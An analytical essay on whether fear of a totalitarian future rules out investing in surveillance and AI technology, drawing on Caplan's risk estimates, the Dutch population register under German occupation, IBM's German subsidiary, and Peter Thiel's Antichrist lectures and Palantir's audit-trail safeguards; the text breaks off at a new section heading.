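# Should fear of a totalitarian future rule out investing in surveillance and AI technology?

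## How an investment could help or hinder a totalitarian future

In June 2025 Ross Douthat, a columnist for the *New York Times*, asked the investor Peter Thiel whether a future tyrant would welcome the surveillance and military tools that Thiel was funding. Thiel had been warning that fear of technological catastrophe could bring to power a world dictator, whom he calls the Antichrist.

Thiel replied that he did not think that was what he was doing. The Nerd Reich's *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?* reprints his reply in a hostile commentary. His fear is religious. *Peter Thiel warns the Antichrist and apocalypse are linked* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a figure who promises peace and safety and delivers a one-world state. But the question does not depend on the theology. It also applies to a pension fund with shares in a camera maker, a private-equity firm that buys a spyware company, and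 an AI company that raises billions while warning what AI could do in a dictator's hands. Each may sincerely fear tyranny and still own some of the tools it could use. These tools include surveillance technology, which collects, combines or analyses data about people so that someone can watch, identify or predict them, and the AI systems that increasingly do the analysis.

### Why technology might make a tyranny last

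Totalitarian rule tries to control all of public and private life and tolerates no independent power. The historian Richard Pipes listed its usual features: an all-embracing official ideology, a single party under a leader, police terror, party control of the media and the army, and central command of the economy. Under ordinary authoritarian rule, a dictator may jail opponents and rig elections but leave most firms, churches and families alone. An investor can therefore help a government commit serious abuses without bringing totalitarianism any closer, and that government need not be a dictatorship. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) cites the international market in surveillance technology as evidence that authoritarian practices also spread outside historically authoritarian states.

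In "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether a totalitarian regime could last. He notes that totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but that the main ones did not stay totalitarian for long. Hitler's Reich lasted less than thirteen years, Soviet killing fell sharply after Stalin died, and China relaxed its control soon after Mao's death. Caplan leans towards thinking this was luck rather than something in the nature of such regimes.

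Only military defeat removed the Nazis. Stalin and Mao starved millions of people but ruled until they died, and reforms came later, when conditions were comparatively good. Caplan argues that the Soviet and Chinese regimes softened because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Those leaders had lost faith partly because they could see richer and freer countries next door. A regime can isolate itself, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, but then it stops learning and falls behind neighbours who may one day be strong enough to overthrow it. A totalitarian world government would face neither problem because it would have no neighbours, which is why Caplan fears world government more than any other political development.

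Caplan writes that better surveillance would help a regime root out dissent but "is unlikely to make totalitarianism last longer". The Soviet Union after Stalin kept a whole nation in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, without needing two-way television sets to watch people. The people who endangered the system were secret sceptics inside the party, one of whom might become leader. Caplan therefore worries about technologies that affect succession: brain scans that expose doubters, genetic tests that keep independent-minded people out of the party, drugs that make a population docile, and life extension, which would remove the need for a successor.

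If Caplan is right, money put into cameras and databases can do a great deal of harm and still contribute little to lock-in, a state of affairs, such as a tyranny, that has become nearly impossible to reverse. Developments since 2008 weaken that reassurance. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists lie detection and video surveillance among the technologies that could let a regime entrench itself, with AI searching vast amounts of data for dissenters. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, explains that a regime with a reliable lie detector could refuse to hire, or could remove, anyone who was not a true believer. Caplan thought surveillance could not supply such a loyalty test, but a company could sell this one as another surveillance product.

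Watching a population used to take a great many people, but AI also brings a "dramatic reduction in the cost and labor" of doing so, according to *From Democracies to Autocracies*. A ruler who needs fewer watchers presumably has fewer subordinates who might lose their nerve. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* argues more broadly that if AI displaces human workers, most people could have much less economic and political power, and so less to withhold from a government they oppose.

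*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will instead make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term, because autonomous AI agents may act seditiously and cannot be intimidated by secret police, while the workers they replace become disaffected. This argument has some force for highly autonomous systems, but little for a police face-matching program, which cannot act on its own. Technology also helps a regime's opponents. Photocopiers and fax machines helped people behind the Iron Curtain to organise, and the philosopher Toby Ord, quoted by 80,000 Hours, mentions the internet and encrypted messages as their successors. Ord thinks the balance could still tip towards control.

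*When Dictators Die* (2016) noted that eleven of the world's 55 dictators were 69 or older, and concluded that their deaths would probably leave their systems standing. This conflicts less than it may seem to with Caplan's stress on succession. The Communist parties of the Soviet Union and China also survived the deaths of Stalin and Mao, but afterward they tried to control less of life. Caplan admits that he has very few cases to reason from, and he counts the entire collapse of the Soviet bloc as roughly one data point.

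Caplan nevertheless gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand years. 80,000 Hours puts the risk much lower because it thinks most long-lasting totalitarianism would not be truly perpetual. The two estimates are partly about different events, however, since Caplan's does not require a regime to last forever. His estimate depends far more on politics than on any particular technology. It drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25% if only one country remains.

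### Risk, complicity and inconsistency

People who object to an investment like Thiel's often treat three separate questions as one. The first is whether the investment raises the risk of a lasting tyranny. The second is whether, even if it does not, the investor is complicit in what others do with the product. The third is whether the investor is inconsistent in funding something they fear. The answer to any one of these can be yes while the answers to the others are no.

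An investment raises the risk of a totalitarian future if that future is more likely with the investment than without it. This depends heavily on replaceability, the extent to which someone else would have supplied the same money or product anyway.

Complicity is responsibility for a wrong that someone else commits, through having knowingly contributed to it. Philosophers disagree about whether the contribution has to make a difference. Christopher Kutz, whose principle Pauer-Studer (2018) quotes, holds people accountable for wrongs they intentionally take part in "independently of the actual difference I make". Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, argues that accomplices must make a difference, and that they do so through what the main wrongdoer does. Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, takes a position between these two. If a motion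 needs three votes and gets four, no single vote was necessary, but each voter still helped to pass it. By that reasoning, an investor may be complicit even if others would have supplied all the same money. Katz adds that a very small contribution may not be enough to make an act wrong once everything else is weighed, so complicity alone does not settle whether the investment is wrong.

Inconsistency between an investor's warnings and investments does not show that the investments are wrong. Thiel has said that the Antichrist would take over by talking about Armageddon nonstop, and The Nerd Reich suggests, fairly, that this description fits Thiel himself. But suppose two investors each put ten million dollars into the same facial-recognition company on the same day. One gives lectures on the coming tyranny and the other has never thought about it. The company spends their money in the same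 way and sells to the same police forces. If the effects of the lecturer's investment make it wrong, then the other investor's is wrong too, even though that investor has not been inconsistent. The lecturer could also become consistent by giving up the fear and keeping the shares, which would protect no one.

Fearing a totalitarian future often doesn't contradict investing in surveillance and AI technology. Caplan takes lasting totalitarianism more seriously than most people do, but he opposes holding back the technologies that he thinks could make it permanent. He thinks that any technology with market demand is extremely difficult to stop, and that the direct benefits are enormous. It would be "madness", he writes, to make everyone die of old age to avert a small risk of murder by the secret police in a thousand years. He would leave the technology to individuals and put governments under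 heavy scrutiny. This position may be too relaxed, but it is coherent, because a person can dread an outcome and also believe that a particular tool, in particular hands, does not make it more likely.

Publicly stating a fear of totalitarianism makes it harder for an investor to plead ignorance. Katz uses an account of complicity developed by Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, under which contributors are responsible only if they believed, or should reasonably have believed, that they were helping someone to do wrong. An investor who has explained on a podcast how a dictator might come to power will have trouble claiming never to have considered the possibility.

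### An illustrative formula

A formula can keep the parts of the risk question separate. It is an illustration only, since nobody has measured the quantities in it:

**change in risk = m × (1 − r) × (h − p)**

Risk here means the probability of a lasting totalitarian regime. An investor puts in an amount of money m, and others would have supplied a share r of it anyway. Each unit of the rest raises the risk by h through harmful uses of the technology and lowers it by p through protective uses.

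Suppose an investor puts in $10 million (m = 10), and others would have supplied 90% of it anyway (r = 0.9). The investor has then added $1 million, since 10 × (1 − 0.9) = 1. Suppose also that each extra million raises the risk of a totalitarian future by three billionths (h = 3) and lowers it by one billionth (p = 1). The investment as a whole then raises the risk by two in a billion. Across some eight billion people, that is statistically equivalent to putting sixteen people under such a regime for certain.

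If nobody else had been willing to pay, r would be 0 and the same investment would raise the risk by 20 in a billion. At an r of 0.99 the rise is 0.2 in a billion, and at 1 there is no rise. Replaceability shrinks the effect but cannot change its sign, which depends on whether h or p is larger. "Someone else would have funded it" is therefore a reason to think that an investment did little harm, but not that it did good. The discount also applies to benefits. With h at 1 and p at 3, the investment would lower the risk by 2 in a billion, and an investor who takes full credit for the terrorists caught while pleading replaceability for the dissidents caught has applied the discount only to the harm.

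Investors often make the stronger claim that the money replacing theirs would have done more harm. The formula leaves this out because it assumes that everyone's money has the same effect. Suppose the numbers above still hold, except that the rival backers are careless and each million from them raises the risk by a net 4 billionths instead of 2. Without the investor, nine million from careless backers adds 36 billionths; with the investor, ten million from more careful backers adds 20. The investment therefore lowers the risk by 16 billionths. The arithmetic is sound, but it also suits anyone who wants to invest. When r is 0.9, the rivals' money has to be just over a ninth more harmful per million for the investment to lower the risk. The whole case for investing can therefore depend on a modest difference in conduct between an actual owner and a hypothetical one, which outsiders can rarely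 check.

It is hard to estimate h and p from the technology alone. Caplan estimates that his 5% would fall to 3% if genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate and parents remain free to use it as they like, but rise to 10% if the screening comes with extensive government regulation. These are one economist's guesses about a technology unlike a camera network, but they show how the same technology could lower or raise the risk depending on who controls it.

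A dual-use technology serves both protective and harmful purposes. Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break* (2025) quotes the writer Haig Hovaness, who calls Palantir's software "inherently Janus-faced" because a government can use it to fight terrorism or a pandemic and also to monitor political opponents. In the formula, h and p are both above zero for such a technology, and someone who points to a real benefit has shown only that p is.

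An investor who accepts this can divest, which means selling a holding for ethical reasons. Economists also call this exit. It ends the investor's stake, but a buyer then holds the shares. The investor can instead use voice, which means staying an owner and pressing the company to change through votes, board seats or negotiation. The change to press for is often a safeguard, a technical, contractual or legal limit on how a tool may be used, such as an audit trail or a banned use. A good safeguard lowers h and leaves most of p intact. According to Hovaness, legal safeguards stop such software from changing from a shield into a cage. But a legal limit binds a government only while someone is willing and able to enforce it, and data can outlast the government that collected it.

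## The Dutch population register under German occupation

The Netherlands built one of the most complete population registers in Europe while it was a neutral democracy. When Germany invaded in May 1940, the government fled to London, and the occupiers took over the register and the officials who ran it. About three-quarters of the country's Jews were dead by the end of the war.

### What the register held

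Dutch municipalities had kept registers since 1850. An entry gave a resident's name, date and place of birth, marital status, occupation, previous address and church denomination (Stadsarchief Delft, 2019). From 1938 each person had a separate card, which followed them whenever they moved. Dutch Genealogy's *Personal record card* likens it to an "administrative twin".

The system owed much to H. W. Methorst, who directed the national statistics office, and Jacob Lentz, who later succeeded him as head of the population registers. In a 1936 article for a German statistical journal, *The National Census and the New Unified System Introduced in the Netherlands*, they described the register as "a collection of paper people" whose purpose was "to give the authorities all the information they desire". They had ordinary uses in mind. According to *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson,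 2001), Methorst wrote in 1938 that following each person "from cradle to grave" would simplify municipal administration and help social research.

### What the occupiers added

Before the invasion, Dutch people could choose whether to carry identity papers. In October 1940 the Germans ordered everyone over 14 to have an identity card, which Lentz designed. DBNL's *Persoonsbewijs in Nederland ingevoerd* describes a card with a photograph, a fingerprint and a background pattern that disappeared under a quartz lamp. German experts thought it considerably harder to forge than their own. The National Holocaust Museum's *Identity Cards and Forgeries* explains that Lentz also set up a central registry of the cards so that officials could check whether a card was genuine. Jews' cards carried a large "J".

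In January 1941 Arthur Seyss-Inquart, the Austrian Nazi who headed the occupation government, ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register. Croes (2006), in *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival*, puts the number who registered at 160,820. The occupiers classed about 140,000 of them as Jews, mostly because they had three or more Jewish grandparents.

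The old register alone could not have produced this list, because it recorded a person's own religion and the occupiers wanted to know about descent. But it made the new order hard to evade, because Amsterdam officials compared the completed forms with the city's register and marked the matching cards (Tammes 2017, *Surviving the Holocaust*). Almost everyone complied. Tammes points out that the authorities already had their religion on file, and that hardly anyone could have guessed what was coming. On the Amsterdam list that Tammes studied, 91.8% of people belonged to a Jewish congregation. Even if nobody had filled in a form, the pre-war entries for religion would therefore have identified roughly nine in ten of the people in Amsterdam whom the occupiers meant to persecute.

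### How the records served the deportations

Seltzer and Anderson distinguish microdata, records that identify individuals, from mesodata, counts for very small areas. The occupiers used both. When a German official demanded an inventory of where Amsterdam's Jews lived, twenty municipal officials prepared a first overview within ten days. On the map that followed, each dot stood for ten Jews, according to Design Museum Den Bosch.

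Lentz's office in The Hague meanwhile turned the registration forms into two card catalogues, one of which went to the German agency that chose whom to send to the Westerbork transit camp. Croes writes that the work took several months, even with the help of 25 typists from the Jewish Council, a body the Germans had set up to control the Jewish population. Rather than wait, the German security police made municipalities hand over lists of their Jewish residents in 1941 and again in 1942.

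The first trains left Westerbork for the death camps in July 1942. From that September, about half of those called up refused to report, but the police had their addresses. Those who left home still faced identity card checks. The cards could be forged, and Alice Cohn, a German Jewish artist who had fled to the Netherlands, altered cards that saved hundreds of people. In March 1943, eight months after the deportations began, members of the resistance attacked Amsterdam's registry office. They destroyed only part of the records, and the Germans executed twelve of the attackers.

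### How much of the death toll the register explains

Griffioen and Zeller, in *The Netherlands*, compare the three occupied countries of Western Europe that historians most often set side by side:

| | Jewish population | Killed | Death rate | Deported Jews whom local police had arrested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 140,000 | about 104,000 | 74% | one in four |
| Belgium | about 66,000 | over 25,000 | 38% | one in six |
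| France | about 320,000 | about 80,000 | 25% | two in three |

Seltzer and Anderson give nearly the same rates (73%, 40% and 25%) and say that the registration systems and identity cards played an important role in the arrests. The historian Johan Blom, whose work Croes summarises, gave particular weight to the Dutch bureaucracy, especially the almost complete registration and the identity card.

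Griffioen and Zeller put more weight on how the Germans ruled. Committed Nazis and the SS dominated the civilian administration in the Netherlands, while generals with other priorities ran Belgium and occupied France. The German police in the Netherlands had almost complete control of the deportations and relied on deception, for example by granting tens of thousands of temporary exemptions and then withdrawing them group by group. In Belgium the police began with violent raids, which frightened the remaining Jews into hiding. Dutch networks for hiding people grew up only after the strikes of April and May 1943, too late for most Jews. Death rates in the three countries did not follow the extent of help from local police, since French police made the largest share of arrests and France had the lowest death rate.

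Croes and Peter Tammes compared survival rates within the Netherlands by matching registration lists from 306 municipalities against a memorial book of the dead. They found that 12% of Jews survived in Winschoten, 25% in Amsterdam and 64% in Tilburg. Registration had worked the same way everywhere, so it could not explain these differences. Croes concludes that it cannot explain the low national rate either.

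That last step goes too far. Suppose, for illustration, that complete registration halved everyone's chance of survival. The survival rate would fall from 80% to 40% in one town and from 40% to 20% in another. The towns would still differ, even though registration had led to the deaths of half the people who would otherwise have survived. Croes does show that registration did not doom everyone on the list, and that local conditions mattered a great deal.

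Later work identifies some of those conditions. *Associating Locality-Level Characteristics With Surviving the Holocaust* (Tammes, 2019) used data on about 118,000 Jews and found higher odds of deportation where more policemen collaborated and lower odds where more Catholics lived. *Religious Minorities and Resistance to Genocide* (Braun, 2016) found that Jews were more likely to evade deportation near the churches of a local religious minority, such as Catholic churches in mostly Protestant regions. Croes suspects that the hunt for people in hiding was unusually fierce in the Netherlands. He estimates that at least 12,000 were caught there, against at most 8,240 in Belgium, though about the same number of people hid in each country. Griffioen and Zeller think the Dutch figure is somewhat too high because it includes people arrested for other offences.

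Tammes's study of Amsterdam weakens one argument for the register's importance. Seltzer and Anderson noted that Jewish refugees in the Netherlands had a lower death rate than Dutch Jews, and thought the best explanation was that refugees had avoided registering. But Tammes's study covers only people who did register, and those born abroad still had an estimated 34% chance of survival, against 24% for otherwise similar people born in the Netherlands. Perhaps those born abroad were quicker to see the danger.

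The register probably raised the death toll, but nobody has established by how much. Some 28,000 Jews went into hiding. About four in five did not, and the police needed little more than an address to find them. Finding those in hiding took informers, detectives and bounty hunters, as well as identity checks.

### IBM and its German subsidiary

The Dutch register had no shareholders. The company people usually accuse in this connection is IBM, which owned about 90% of Dehomag, a German supplier of punched-card machines. Clerks recorded each person's details as holes in a card, and the machines could sort and count the cards by religion, occupation or any other recorded detail. Dehomag processed the Prussian returns of Germany's 1933 census, which asked about religion.

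In *IBM and the Holocaust* (2001), the journalist Edwin Black charged that IBM had knowingly supplied technology that helped the Nazis identify and persecute Jews. He extended the argument to the Netherlands, contrasting the death rate among Jews there with the rate in France, and credited René Carmille, the head of the French statistical service, with sabotaging the count of Jews in France. Seltzer and Anderson instead placed Carmille among the officials whose plans for new data collection exposed vulnerable people to further risk. The two accounts are not quite incompatible, since Carmille also worked for the resistance and died in Dachau.

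Historians such as Michael Thad Allen, who reviewed Black's book in 2002, accept that the regime used the machines but think Black exaggerated their importance. The Dutch evidence mostly supports the critics. The steps that Croes describes required forms, typists, card catalogues and municipal lists, and arresting officers did not need tabulators. The Nazis also killed a larger share of the Jews in Poland and Lithuania than in the Netherlands, although they relied far more on ghettos and mass shootings there than on card files.

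This is relevant to how much difference IBM made. Whether IBM was complicit also depends on what its managers and owners believed, or should reasonably have believed, about their customer.

### What an investor of the 1930s could have foreseen

Someone buying IBM shares in 1933 could read in the newspapers about the boycott of Jewish shops and the dismissal of Jewish officials. In 1935 the Nuremberg Laws took away Jews' citizenship. The regime's interest in statistics was also public. Responsible Data's *Dangerous Data* quotes the statistician Friedrich Zahn, who called Hitler's government "statistics-friendly" in the same journal that published Methorst and Lentz. An investor who knew what Dehomag sold could have foreseen that this customer might use it against Jews. Hardly anyone could have foreseen the death camps, but persecution was reason enough to object, and harm can be foreseeable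 even when its worst form is not. Norway's wealth fund now makes foreseeability part of a formal test.

The objection also had to come early to have an effect. After the United States entered the war, a German custodian took charge of Dehomag and the machines stayed where they were, so an American shareholder who sold in 1942 would not have removed any of them.

Supporters of the Dutch register had much less warning. Their own government was democratic, and the country had stayed out of the First World War. They would have had to predict an invasion and then a genocide. But they could have known that governments had used lists of a minority's members to expel them. Seltzer and Anderson describe how agents of the US War Department took censuses of the Choctaw, Creek and Cherokee in the 1830s in connection with their forced expulsion. A cautious official might have asked what a hostile government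 would do with the entry for religion, and left it out.

The Dutch authorities removed it shortly after the war. The great advantage of this safeguard is that nobody has to enforce it later. However, Seltzer and Anderson observe that some minorities' own advocates want detailed records, because these can reveal discrimination. Officials also cannot always predict what to omit, since persecutors have sometimes targeted city dwellers or the educated.

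### How a later regime inherits a tool

A government that seizes a register usually gets its staff as well. According to Jurriën Rood's book on Lentz, which DataEthics' *Population Improvement 2.0* discusses, Lentz was neither an antisemite nor a convinced supporter of the occupiers. He wanted to make a very good system, and the occupiers let him. Seltzer and Anderson found the same pattern in other twentieth-century cases, where professional zeal and bureaucratic opportunism seemed to matter more than ideology. These cases give an investor reason to doubt that a company's technology is safe because its engineers are decent people.

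Decades can pass between a population register's creation and its use in mass killing. In the 1930s Belgian colonial officials in Rwanda used a register to fix who was Hutu and who was Tutsi. It remained in use after Belgium reversed its policy in 1959 and Rwanda became independent in 1962, and in April 1994 the organisers of the genocide used it to plan killings.

Population records can also be used against people without a change of government. The US Census Bureau began publishing special figures on Japanese Americans two days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and later gave the army maps showing how many lived on each city block. The army interned them. Congress suspended the confidentiality of census records for the duration of the war, but the bureau's director had already been willing to ignore the confidentiality law.

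In the earlier formula, h must therefore cover everyone who might control a technology while it is in use. The Dutch case is much weaker evidence about whether such a tool makes tyranny last. The identity card helped the police hunt resistance members as well as Jews, but the occupation still ended when Germany lost the war.

The Dutch case also doesn't show how likely a population register is to be misused. Seltzer and Anderson list ten documented cases of misuse or attempted misuse, six of them from the Holocaust, but they chose these cases because something had gone wrong. Nobody has made a comparable list of registers that were never used for persecution. Methorst and Lentz mention that Belgium had kept a population register since 1847, three years longer than the Netherlands, and Denmark since 1924. Most Jews in Belgium survived, and nearly all Jews in Denmark escaped to Sweden in 1943.

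## Peter Thiel and the founding of Palantir

Unlike the officials who built the Dutch population register, who made no plans for a hostile government, the founders of Palantir say they thought about misuse from the start. Their company sells software that lets an organisation combine and search records from separate databases. Its customers include the CIA, the FBI, banks, police forces and immigration authorities. Thiel, Alex Karp, Joe Lonsdale and others started it soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They named it after the seeing stones in *The Lord of the Rings*, which elves made for good purposes but later fell into the wrong hands. Lonsdale, who left long ago but kept shares, describes the name as a deliberate warning.

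Palantir is therefore a better test than the Dutch register of whether an investor's fear of tyranny makes a surveillance tool any safer.

### How Thiel thinks a world dictator could take power

Thiel explained his reasoning in October 2024, in an interview with the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. He began with two stories from around 1900, by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov and the English priest Robert Hugh Benson, in which the Antichrist, a charismatic man, becomes ruler of the world. Neither writer explains convincingly why everyone submits to him, and Thiel complains that the Antichrist just gives hypnotic speeches.

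Thiel thinks the atomic bomb fills this gap in the plot, because since 1945 people have been able to imagine the end of the world. A leader who talks constantly about Armageddon can now frighten them into accepting his rule, which they would once have refused. He offers "peace and safety", a phrase from St Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians. In *The Pope and the Antichrist*, published in First Things, Thiel and Sam Wolfe call it a "totalitarian peace and safety".

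A government that promises to remove dangers such as pandemics, nuclear war and rogue AI has to act across borders and police people very closely. Thiel is thinking here of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work on controlling dangerous technologies. To stop anyone from programming a forbidden AI, Thiel says, the government would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere". No outside power could check it and nobody could move away. He compares the result to "East Germany with no escape". Caplan fears world government for much the same reason, though he doesn't draw on the Bible as Thiel does.

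Such a state would also halt technological progress, and Thiel believes stagnation leads to tyranny on its own. When an economy stops growing, one group can gain only what another loses, and he expects politics to become "much more autocratic, much more totalitarian". He accepts that new technologies are dangerous but thinks not developing them is even more dangerous. This point matters most to an investor because, if he is right, funding technology generally makes tyranny less likely, and refusing to invest also endangers freedom.

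Frightened people do give governments new powers. Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after 11 September, and Thiel counts it among the foundations of modern financial surveillance. But the fear of terrorism strengthened national agencies, some of which became Palantir's first customers, and did not produce a world government.

In September and October 2025 Thiel gave four private lectures on the Antichrist at the Commonwealth Club, a public-affairs forum in San Francisco. Fortune's *Peter Thiel is delivering 4 private sold-out lectures at a club* (2025) announced them as off the record, but recordings leaked. According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures*, he said this century's Antichrist is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He named Bostrom, the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg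 as the Antichrist's "legionnaires". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, writes that Thiel considers such people naive helpers rather than villains.

Thiel also called the United States the natural candidate for both the Antichrist and the *katechon*, the New Testament's word for whatever holds the Antichrist back. He described it as "ground zero of the one-world state" and of the resistance to it. Lonsdale, in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, calls this one of Thiel's most unsettling points, because a country that began by restraining world empires could become one.

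Thiel said that part of the machinery already exists in tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions. He returned to this theme in October 2026. *Peter Thiel is a ROME Guy, No Surprise*, a hostile account by VisuNews (2026), describes him holding out a fistful of cash to his audience and then explaining that the Antichrist would strictly control payments everywhere.

Lichtenberg objects that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel. That is a good reason not to take Thiel's word for it, though a theory can serve its author's interests and still be true. The more serious problem is that the theory offers little guidance about Palantir. If America is the most likely home of both the world state and the resistance to it, then software that strengthens American agencies could help either one. In the earlier formula, h and p would both be large, and even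 an investor who accepted everything in the lectures could not tell which was larger.

### Douthat's question and Thiel's answer

Douthat asked Thiel about a ruler who had used the fear of technology to impose order on the world. Such a ruler might forbid further progress and still be delighted with what Palantir had already built. Wouldn't it be ironic, Douthat asked, if the man who worried in public about the Antichrist hastened the Antichrist's arrival? The Nerd Reich reprints Thiel's answer. "Look, there are all these different scenarios," he said. "I obviously don't think that that's what I'm doing." Douthat said that he didn't think so either, and asked instead how the world might come to accept permanent authoritarian rule.

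The claim that the Antichrist is a Luddite does not give a fuller answer, because such a ruler could still use Palantir. Douthat's imaginary tyrant stops new technology but keeps what already exists. Thiel's own scenario requires the same thing, because nobody can monitor every keystroke without surveillance technology.

Thiel came closer to an answer in the lectures. The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.‘* quotes him as saying that companies like PayPal and Palantir "get partially co-opted" but will never be "simply in sync with DC". This is a much more modest claim, in which he concedes that the state already uses these companies partly for its own purposes and relies on their remaining independence. Palantir earns just over half its revenue from government clients, according to the New Statesman (2025).

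Thiel's remarks about money also conflict with Palantir's business. Its customers include banks, and *Palantir Connects the Dots With Big Data* (Lev-Ram, 2016) describes how Santander used the software to check whether its account holders had links to crime. By 2012 the board that oversaw federal stimulus spending was using Palantir to spot fraud (Washingtonian, 2012). These are respectable uses, and most people would want a bank to notice a human trafficker. But if Thiel counts the Treasury's financial surveillance as part of the coming tyranny, he cannot treat financial surveillance as harmless when Palantir sells the software for it.

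### How hard Thiel's money was to replace

Several leading Silicon Valley firms declined to invest in Palantir in 2004, including Sequoia Capital, whose partner Michael Moritz seemed not to be listening to the pitch, according to Briefly's *From CIA cash to local police*. One venture capitalist suggested trying In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture fund, which became the first outside investor. The New Statesman attributes the company's early failures to software that could not yet deliver the insights Karp promised. Accounts of the early financing usually put In-Q-Tel's investment at about $2 million and that of Thiel and his firm, Founders Fund, at about $30 million.

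By 2016 Palantir had raised about $2 billion, some of it from the hedge fund Tiger Global, and Lev-Ram reported a valuation of about $20 billion. Any one investor was therefore much easier to replace than in the company's early days. Suppose, for illustration, that if an investor had stayed out, others would have supplied 10% of a $30 million investment in 2005 and 95% of the same sum in 2015. The early investor then adds $27 million and the late one $1.5 million. Thiel therefore can't reasonably say that his money made little difference, as someone who invested after Palantir had succeeded could.

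Palantir may have needed Thiel's money, but similar software might have been developed without it. IBM and Splunk sold competing products, and Alec Ross, a former State Department adviser whom Lev-Ram quotes, predicted that Palantir would not have a monopoly on this kind of capability. Without Thiel, American agencies would probably have used worse software for some years and then bought something similar to Palantir's.

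The number of years depends on how good Palantir was. Lonsdale writes that Silicon Valley's best technologists were far ahead of government IT departments, and that Palantir's software helped to prevent dozens of attacks on the United States. If he is right about the technical lead, the founders deserve a good deal of credit for preventing attacks that no other software would have stopped, and they bear more responsibility for any abuse that a rival's software would not have made possible. Outsiders can't check the number of attacks prevented because the details are secret. Karp will not discuss the company's national security successes, and Palantir has never confirmed or denied that it helped to find Osama bin Laden.

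### Whether better analysis means less surveillance

Thiel argues that Palantir protects freedom. He told Lev-Ram that during the war on terrorism the government was collecting more data than it could analyse, and that if Palantir helped officials make sense of it, "they could end indiscriminate surveillance". On this view, an agency that can identify the few people who matter does not need to watch everyone else.

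In Karp's slightly different version, Palantir protects societies from "hitting the button against all civil liberties", presumably after another terrible attack. This fits Thiel's theory well. If fear brings tyrants to power, a tool that prevents the next catastrophe also takes away their opportunity. Someone who shared Thiel's fear could have found this a good reason to fund Palantir in 2004.

The National Security Agency collected the phone records of most Americans in bulk for years while Palantir was selling to US intelligence agencies. It stopped in 2015 because Edward Snowden had exposed the practice and Congress changed the law. This is imperfect evidence against Thiel's prediction, since collection might have grown even more without Palantir, and it isn't clear that anyone used Palantir's software on those records. But there is also a more general reason to doubt the prediction,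 which is that software that gets more out of each record gives an agency more reason to collect records. Thiel's argument holds only if officials want a fixed amount of knowledge and stop collecting when they have it.

Palantir also often says that it does not collect anything. In a reply to critics of its work for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), it said that it provides no "surveillance or collection tools" and only helps customers use information they can already access. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court showed in February 2023 why this defence is incomplete. The case concerned laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let police analyse their stored data automatically. Police in Hesse were doing so thousands of times a year with a version of Palantir's software.

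The court held that linking records can be a separate intrusion on people's rights from collecting them, because the links can reveal things that no single record did. A person might be a witness in one file, a car owner in another and a neighbour of a suspect in a third. None of these facts is incriminating, but together they can put an innocent person under investigation. The judges found that the two laws set too low a threshold for such analysis, but did not forbid the analysis itself. They struck down Hamburg's law and gave Hesse until the end of September to rewrite its own. Hesse did so and kept the software.

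In Germany, Palantir maintained that its customers alone decide, within the law, which data matter to an investigation. The ruling is compatible with that, and in one way it helps the company's case by showing that a democracy can use this software and still restrain its police. But the restraint came from a court that the police had to obey, after citizens complained, not from any feature of the software.

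### What an audit trail can do

Lonsdale emphasizes the product most. He writes that Palantir's founders built in audit trails that nobody could delete, so that senior leaders could "watch the watchers". These audit trails and access controls are the company's main technical safeguards.

Access controls determine who can see what. In a typical system, each record or part of a record has a label, and each user has a set of permissions. When a detective searches for a name, the software compares the labels with the detective's permissions and returns only what the detective may see. It can also mask, or hide, a home address until a supervisor approves a request. Some systems also require users to enter a reason, such as a case number, before they can see anything.

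An audit log records who searched for whom, when, and for what stated reason. Engineers often make such a log hard to falsify by chaining its entries. The software turns each entry into a short code, called a hash, and stores that code in the next entry. If someone alters or removes an entry, the codes no longer match, and an auditor can see where the chain broke. A second copy kept elsewhere prevents a dishonest administrator from rebuilding the whole chain undetected.

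Suppose a detective looks up a former girlfriend's new address. The access controls will probably allow it, because detectives need to look up addresses. But the log will show a search that isn't linked to any case, and an inspector who reads it can have the detective disciplined. Palantir's safeguards are probably better against this kind of abuse than those of a filing cabinet or a shared spreadsheet, which may leave no trace of who looked.

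The detective gets into trouble because the inspector disapproves, but if the order to misuse the system comes from the top, nobody in the chain of command has a reason to object. Lonsdale acknowledges that "those running the system can change the policy as they see fit", although the founders added warnings. After such a change, the log would still record every search accurately, and every search would comply with the new policy. An undeletable log in The Hague in 1941 would have shown who compiled the lists of Jewish residents, but only the occupiers would have been entitled to read it.

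Leaders can also weaken oversight by dismissing the people who carry it out, which requires no change to Palantir's software. In January 2025 President Trump removed about seventeen inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside federal agencies. In March the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, cut nearly all the staff of its civil rights office.

Prospect describes a secret programme in New Orleans that combined police data with public records and social media to predict who would commit crimes. Palantir worked on it for six years. Critics alleged that the programme had entrenched racial bias, which Palantir denied. The secrecy was also a problem, because residents who did not know about the programme could not ask what its logs contained.

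About a decade after he stopped running the company, Lonsdale wrote of the audit trails, "I hope these are still in place." A founder's good intentions offer the public limited protection if even he doesn't know whether the audit trails are still in use.

### Whether ICE would have bought something worse

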